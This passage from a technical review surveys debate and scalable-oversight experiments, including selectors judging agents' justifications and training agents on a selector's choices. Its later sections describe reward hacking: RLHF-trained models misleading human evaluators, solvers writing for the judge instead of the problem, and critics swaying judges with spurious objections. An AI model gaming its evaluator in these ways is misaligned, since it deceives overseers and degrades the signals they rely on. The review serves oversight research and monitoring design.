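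One possible reason was that the writers had argued independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument to each argument and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. When the judges saw only quotations, they chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time and wrongly 17.5 per cent, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they chose correctly 72.2 per cent of the time and wrongly 20.7 per cent. The difference was not significant, and there was no sign that the replies helped.

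These judges could look at the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Their debaters, most of them members of a university debate team, could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

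When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debates and 80 per cent after consultancies. GPT-4 consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for human consultants, which left an opponent little to expose. GPT-4 debaters also engaged less well with each other's arguments, with judges rating them 1.6 out of 5 on this measure and human debaters 2.5.

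Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent with access to the same evidence fails to refute it. Their human consultants, who argued without an opponent, quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, yet judges made more mistakes with the consultants. A judge can count the lack of a refutation in a claim's favor only after the opponent has had a chance to reply. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

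### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of reading questions, again hid the story from the judge, and had stronger models debate. This time debate did better than consultancy with both human and model judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They then varied how persuasive the debaters were. In the main method, a model wrote several versions of each argument, up to 32, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debaters met in a tournament and received Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first wins with probability

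1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points, for instance, means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. As a result, judges were more accurate when they heard more persuasive debaters. With consultants, however, selecting for persuasion helped those who defended wrong answers more than those who defended right ones, and judges became less accurate.

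This is the best evidence for the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the result depends heavily on the quotations. The software checked each quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only those that matched. When debaters could argue but not quote, judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it. When debaters could only quote, judges were more accurate than when they read both quotations and arguments. So the debater with the right answer got its advantage mainly from quotations, and free argument helped its opponent. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, quotations had also helped readers, while arguments had not.

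In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the debaters also knew something that the judge did not, so some of the gain from debate could come from the judge receiving evidence it lacked. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a model judge was right 92.5 per cent of the time when it read the story itself, compared with 75.6 per cent when it read debates. If a selector can read the same documents as the agents, giving it the documents is likely to help more than having the agents argue about them.

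### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge sees everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of two-option questions, six of which hid nothing from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and four models acted as judges. Debate generally beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant defends a wrong answer half of the time. The judge answering the question alone is a stronger baseline.

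On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as capable as the debaters. Debate might then work best with a judge somewhat weaker than the debaters, though four judges are too few to establish this.

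Here too, every debater was more convincing when it defended the right answer. But on the questions with nothing hidden, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, whereas it did for Khan and colleagues. The debaters had gone through training that rewards honesty, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods, so the advantage could be smaller among agents without that training.

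Most of these experiments assign answers to the debaters, whereas agents in a selection system normally choose their own. Kenton and colleagues approximated free choice by using the cases where an agent defended the answer it would have given anyway. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, this answer was right 84 per cent of the time. A judge who heard only that agent tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent also argued, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. The strongest judge was about as accurate either way, and the weaker judges did worse with the opponent. An opponent that must always object is a disadvantage when the first agent is usually right, for the same reason that overruling a reliable majority is.

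#### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the requirement that one agent object to the other's answer. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a critic reads the solution and may agree or disagree. A weaker judge sees the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic, but the proposer still defends its own solution. This makes the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer than when the consultant must defend wrong answers.

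They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore does badly even when most solutions are right. For a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, the table also shows how often it worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the agents had written.

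| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

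The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. The critic was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did alone, and the judge checked less when it had the critic's opinion to rely on.

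In the three successful pairs, the judges' acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that unanswered justifications mostly made judges more lenient. A useful critic makes the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones (higher discriminability, in signal detection terms), not just stricter.

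The explanation fits all five pairs, but Elasky and colleagues warn that five is a small number. Both conditions held in the successful pairs and both failed in the others, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would have been enough. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge working without the critic did better than it had under the original prompt.

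### People and models as judges of the same debates

In these experiments, judges usually began with little idea of the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked whether a debate can correct a judge who already holds a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement is that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it dealt only with exploratory research. Someone who believes that no such aircraft ever existed will probably accept the false statement and reject the true one.

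Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence score, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The study collected 507 decisions from people, divided among five conditions: consultancy, debate, debate followed by a question on a related point, group discussion, and discussion with two models. In each condition, about half of the people began with the right general belief.

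The table compares accuracy before and after for people and for models to which the researchers had assigned no belief.

| Judge and procedure | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
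| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The gain for people comes from only one of the five conditions. The percentages fit a group of 92, in which 38 people were right before the debate and 53 after it. Because the group started below 50 per cent, guessing at random the second time would also have raised its accuracy. If all 92 people guessed, 53 or more would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The debates improved people's answers, but the group's final accuracy is weak evidence that it could tell the true statements from the false ones.

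Consultancy produced no gain, though its group started 10 points higher and had less room to improve. If that group had 80 people, as its percentages suggest, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. After the debate, 58.4 per cent of people correctly answered a question on a related point, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original question beforehand. The 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than guessing either.

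Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Most of the facts were probably in the commercial models' training data, since these models were right at least 84 per cent of the time before the debate. Debate could therefore add little and could still lead them to abandon a right answer. Gemma, a small model, seems instead to have done worse because it failed to follow the debate. The title's contrast between humans and weaker models is too simple, because the two groups also differed in the information they had at the start.

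#### Letting the judges talk

Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss the question with one another after the debate. Discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after. A vote over separate answers did better than any other group method. When votes were weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time after the debate, up from 45.8 per cent before it (p = 0.028).

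In the model panels, the researchers prompted some judges with the right general belief and others with the wrong one. Sometimes a single judge, or a minority of a larger panel, had the right answer after the debate. The table shows how often minority judges changed sides during the discussion.

| Panel | Right minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
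| 7 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies of one model, judges with the right answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong answer, although they had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive. The evidence is weak, because the difference was not significant after controlling for the judges' confidence (p = 0.22). The prompts may also have made the judges with the wrong answer more stubborn. The pattern reversed in panels of mixed models, but those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the cause.

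Pressure from the majority is better established. In the panels of three copies, minority judges changed their answers 25.1 per cent of the time and majority judges 8.2 per cent. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion. Committees of agents can lose correct answers in the same way, so a system with several selectors should record each one's choice before they see one another's.

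### When a reply is worth its cost

Several of these studies compared longer debates with shorter ones, and none found that more rounds made the judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues ran up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two, while the weaker judges became less accurate as the debates went on. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates between models trained by arguing against copies of themselves. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, keeping only the critic's first message and removing the replies made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

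A three-round debate between two agents takes six arguments, while selection from their justifications takes two. On this evidence, the other four are usually wasted, and the money is better spent on one independent critique. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic reads the solution before writing, so even its first message can name a specific error. Debaters who write their openings at the same time, each for its own answer, may never address the step on which the other's argument depends. More skilled agents might make better use of later rounds, and training could teach them to.

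A critique is most likely to help under three conditions.

- **The judge can check the evidence.** In the World Cup example, the agent that answered Doha could quote a line from an atlas, and software could confirm that the line is there. If it can only insist that Doha is the capital, the agent that answered Dubai can insist just as firmly on the opposite.
- **The judge can follow the dispute.** It doesn't have to be able to find the error, but it must be able to confirm the error once it knows where to look. For a program, the critic might give an input on which the program fails, which the judge can run.
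- **One side can show the error.** If all the agents share a mistake, none of them will object to it. An agent that merely holds a different opinion gives the judge nothing to check.

Before adding a critic, a designer can extend the held-out test by having the critic and the selector independently mark the stored candidates as right or wrong. If the critic isn't clearly better, its objections will probably add little. If it is, the designer can test whether critiques raise the selector's accuracy by having it choose once with the original justifications and once with the critiques added. In deployment, the critic is needed only when the agents disagree or the designer has reason to suspect a shared mistake, so easy questions don't use the extra computation.

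## Training agents on the selector's choices

In most of the experiments so far, the selector's decisions did not change the agents. A designer can instead reward an agent each time the selector picks its candidate. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes the agents more likely to write text like the winning candidate's and less likely to write text like the losing candidates'. This differs from AgentAuditor's training, which changed the selector that reads the justifications rather than the agents that write them.

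After training on many questions, the agents write whatever gets their answers selected. That may be better reasoning, or more convincing reasoning for answers that are no better than before. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better.

### Two ways to win more often

Let a be the share of an agent's answers that are right, s₊ the share of its right answers that the selector picks, and s₋ the share of its wrong answers that the selector picks. The selector then picks the agent's candidate at the rate

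a · s₊ + (1 − a) · s₋

Suppose an agent is right 60 per cent of the time, and the selector picks 70 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. The agent then wins 54 per cent of the time. Its win rate rises to 66 per cent if its accuracy rises to 90 per cent, or if its accuracy stays at 60 per cent but the selector starts picking 60 per cent of its wrong answers. Both changes earn the same reward, so the agent will tend to learn the easier one.

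A second example, also with illustrative numbers, shows that the easier change can raise an agent's score more even when the selector gives more weight to soundness. The selector scores each justification as 0.6 × soundness + 0.4 × fluency, with both rated from 0 to 1. A rival agent has a soundness of 0.80 and a fluency of 0.40, for a score of 0.64. One unit of training raises the learning agent's soundness by 0.02 or its fluency by 0.05.

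| Learning agent | Soundness | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| After ten units on soundness | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| After ten units on fluency | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

A unit spent on fluency adds 0.020 to the score, while a unit spent on soundness adds only 0.012. The agent therefore overtakes its rival by writing more fluently, though its arguments are as weak as before. If the rival trains on fluency too, it regains the lead with a score of 0.84. Once an agent reaches the maximum for fluency, only soundness can raise its score further, but a real selector probably has other weaknesses that are also easy to exploit.

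Training can also break a link between justifications and correctness that was real when the designer measured it. Suppose fluent justifications accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, so a selector that favors fluency chooses well. Agents rewarded for being selected will learn to write fluently for wrong answers too, and fluency will become only weak evidence of correctness. A rank AUC measured on the untrained agents' candidates may therefore not hold for the trained agents' candidates.

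### Learning from human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that this happens in ordinary training. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model against a second model that predicts which outputs people will approve of. Wen and colleagues tested whether the trained model would also mislead real people without being instructed to.

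For reading questions, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to choose between two answers about a long passage and argue for its choice. They used two rewards. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies, so it in effect rewarded the model for being selected. For programming, they rewarded another small model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

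Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators could read the passage or run the program, but did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
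| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so the model chose the same wrong answer both times. In the reading rows, as in the fixed-answer test, only the argument changed, and acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 points.

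Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. The untrained model sometimes contradicted itself or cited evidence that made no sense, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent, their invented or selective evidence was more believable, and their fallacies were harder to spot.

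When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead people. The models were small and the evaluators were short of time, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

### A verifier that learns from its mistakes

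A designer who knows the correct answers can reward correctness alone, but the justifications may get worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on school arithmetic problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

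Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round had three steps:

1. Train the verifier on solutions whose correctness is known, so that it scores right ones above wrong ones.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
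3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The reward for a solution was

R = ±V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise

V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role, including this one. The sign is positive if the solution fits the role and negative if it does not. In the earlier printer problem, suppose a solution scores 0.5 above average. If its answer is 96, the helpful prover earns 0.5 and the sneaky prover loses 0.5. If its answer is 120, the rewards are reversed. A solution that scores below average receives a reward of −1 in either role, whatever its answer.

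Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were correct much more often than the original model's and about as easy to check. They were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The verifier also became better at selection. When Kirchner and colleagues had it pick the most convincing solution from pools in which exactly half were correct, it picked correct ones more often in later rounds. New provers that they trained to fool it needed more and more training to succeed. The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. People found them harder to detect, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

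The gap in size between the two models mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

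The results differ from those of Wen and colleagues for at least two reasons. The prover's reward depended on true correctness as well as on persuasion, and the verifier kept learning from the solutions that had fooled it. Both require known answers, but a selector is most useful on questions whose answers are unknown. A designer would therefore have to train on questions with known answers and test whether the gains carry over to the others.

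### An opponent during training

When the designer has no answers to train on, an opposing agent can provide some of the pressure towards correctness. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) applied this idea to treatment decisions for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The baseline policy chose treatments only for their effect on patients, while another policy learned to choose treatments that it could also justify.

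Whenever the two policies were compared on a patient, two further agents took turns showing a judge single items from the patient's 44 recorded measurements, each in support of one of the treatments. The judge, a small neural network trained on preferences between treatments, saw only those items and decided which treatment they justified better. The learning policy's reward at each step was

(1 − λ) · rᵉ + λ · rᵈ

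where rᵉ is the reward for the patient's outcome, rᵈ is the reward for winning the debate, and λ sets the balance between them.

The judge strongly preferred the resulting treatments to the baseline's, and the policy lost hardly any performance on patient outcomes. Rewards worked about as well when the judge saw a few chosen items as when it saw the whole record. Sukovic and Radanovic also trained some of the arguing agents against a very strong adversary, which got 100,000 training steps for every 4,000 of the agent's own. They report that agents trained by debate learned to choose evidence that was hard for an opponent to refute.

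Every item of evidence these agents used came from the patient's record, so they could select evidence misleadingly but not invent it. Language models that write their own justifications can also invent evidence. Earlier attempts to train such models as debaters had not clearly made judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first gain in judge accuracy from this kind of training, on reading questions where the debaters defended assigned answers.

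#### Debate training on mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward instead of people. They compared three rewards, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

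- **Judge alone.** The judge reads the solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of votes in favour.
- **Debate.** A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, first writes a short critique, and the judge reads both texts. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
- **True answers.** A program compares the final answer with the reference answer. This shows what the model could learn from a perfect judge.

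On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with true answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and true answers.

The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The solver increasingly wrote text aimed at the judge instead of the problem, and the judge's own checks became shorter and more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2-point difference at the peak, because a designer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

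To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. For example, if a judge sees 75 right and 25 wrong answers and accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.47. If training leads it to accept 72 right and 21 wrong answers, its acceptance rate rises from 75 to 93 per cent and its MCC falls to 0.20. Its accuracy falls only from 80 to 76 per cent, which a designer could easily overlook.

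In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without the critic and held up much longer with it. Some of that stability may come from slower learning, because for debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. They also did only three training runs with the judge alone and four with debate. Their statistical comparison treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which, as they acknowledge, makes the difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is.

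#### The critic learns to win too

The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only for votes against the solver. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Without a length limit, the critic's texts grew and it won almost every time. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy collapsed in those preliminary runs. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

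Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard a dishonest critic as tolerable because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. That reasoning does not apply to a system that keeps using the trained critic to help a selector, because a critic that has learned to object to everything could lead the system to reject correct answers.

Other researchers have had the same trouble with critics. Kenton and colleagues describe another group's concurrent experiment, which used easier mathematics problems and also had a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the other group limited the length of the model's reasoning. In both experiments, the solver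 improved while the critic exploited the judge. Carro and colleagues list preventing such exploitation as an open problem in debate training.

More debate helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge performed best when the solver could answer the critique, less well with the critique alone, and worst with neither. With the standard judge, the solver's reply brought no advantage, as in most debates without training. The solver and the critic both used more aggressive rhetoric with the weak judge, so milder rhetoric does not explain the better results.

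#### Rewarding the better of two solutions

In the closest test of selection as a reward, Kenton and colleagues showed a judge two solutions to the same problem and gave the one it preferred a reward of 1 and the other 0. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one beside it easier to recognise. The experiment was preliminary and had no separate set of test problems, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect is.

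One possible reason is that a forced choice often has nothing to do with correctness. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and its two attempts are independent, exactly one of them is right in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of cases. In the other 58 per cent, both are right or both are wrong, so the selector rewards one of them for some other reason. Real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, which makes such cases more common. A designer could let the selector declare a tie, or train only on pools where the agents' answers differ. With the second remedy, the selector would still choose between different wrong answers on style.

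### What to monitor during training

The average selection rate is uninformative when all N candidates come from agents in training, because the selector picks one of them every time and the rate is always 1/N. Kenton and colleagues faced a similar problem, since a win rate can stay stable while both sides change. They therefore had solvers from one stage of training face critics from slightly earlier and later stages.

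The designer of a selection system can store candidates from before training and have new ones compete against them. When the new candidates win more often, the agents are probably answering better if accuracy on the same questions also rises. If accuracy is flat or falling, the agents have mainly learned to persuade.

The questions must have known answers as well as stay out of training, because a rising selection rate on unseen questions could still come from reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues found that a reward from a judge carried over to new problems more fully than a reward from true answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

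The designer should also repeat the fixed-answer test at regular intervals, having each new version of the agent write justifications for the same stored set of right and wrong answers. The designer can then track how the selector's acceptance threshold and discriminability change between versions. Agents may write differently when they defend an answer they did not choose, so it helps to add the comparison that Wen and colleagues used, on questions that the agent gets wrong both before and after training.

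Reading a few justifications by hand is a poor substitute, because the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment did that and the trained models still misled them. Looking inside the model did not help either. A detector that had recognised deliberately planted faults almost perfectly in another model did little or no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of correct answers. This judge may miss some of the same errors as the weaker judge, so a designer should first compare the two on questions with known answers.

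When accuracy starts to fall, the designer can return to a saved earlier version of the agents. Resuming training with the same selector would probably lead to the same exploits. Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest first training the selector on the wrong answers that fooled it. Those answers should come from a separate set of questions, so that the monitoring questions remain new to the selector as well as to the agents.
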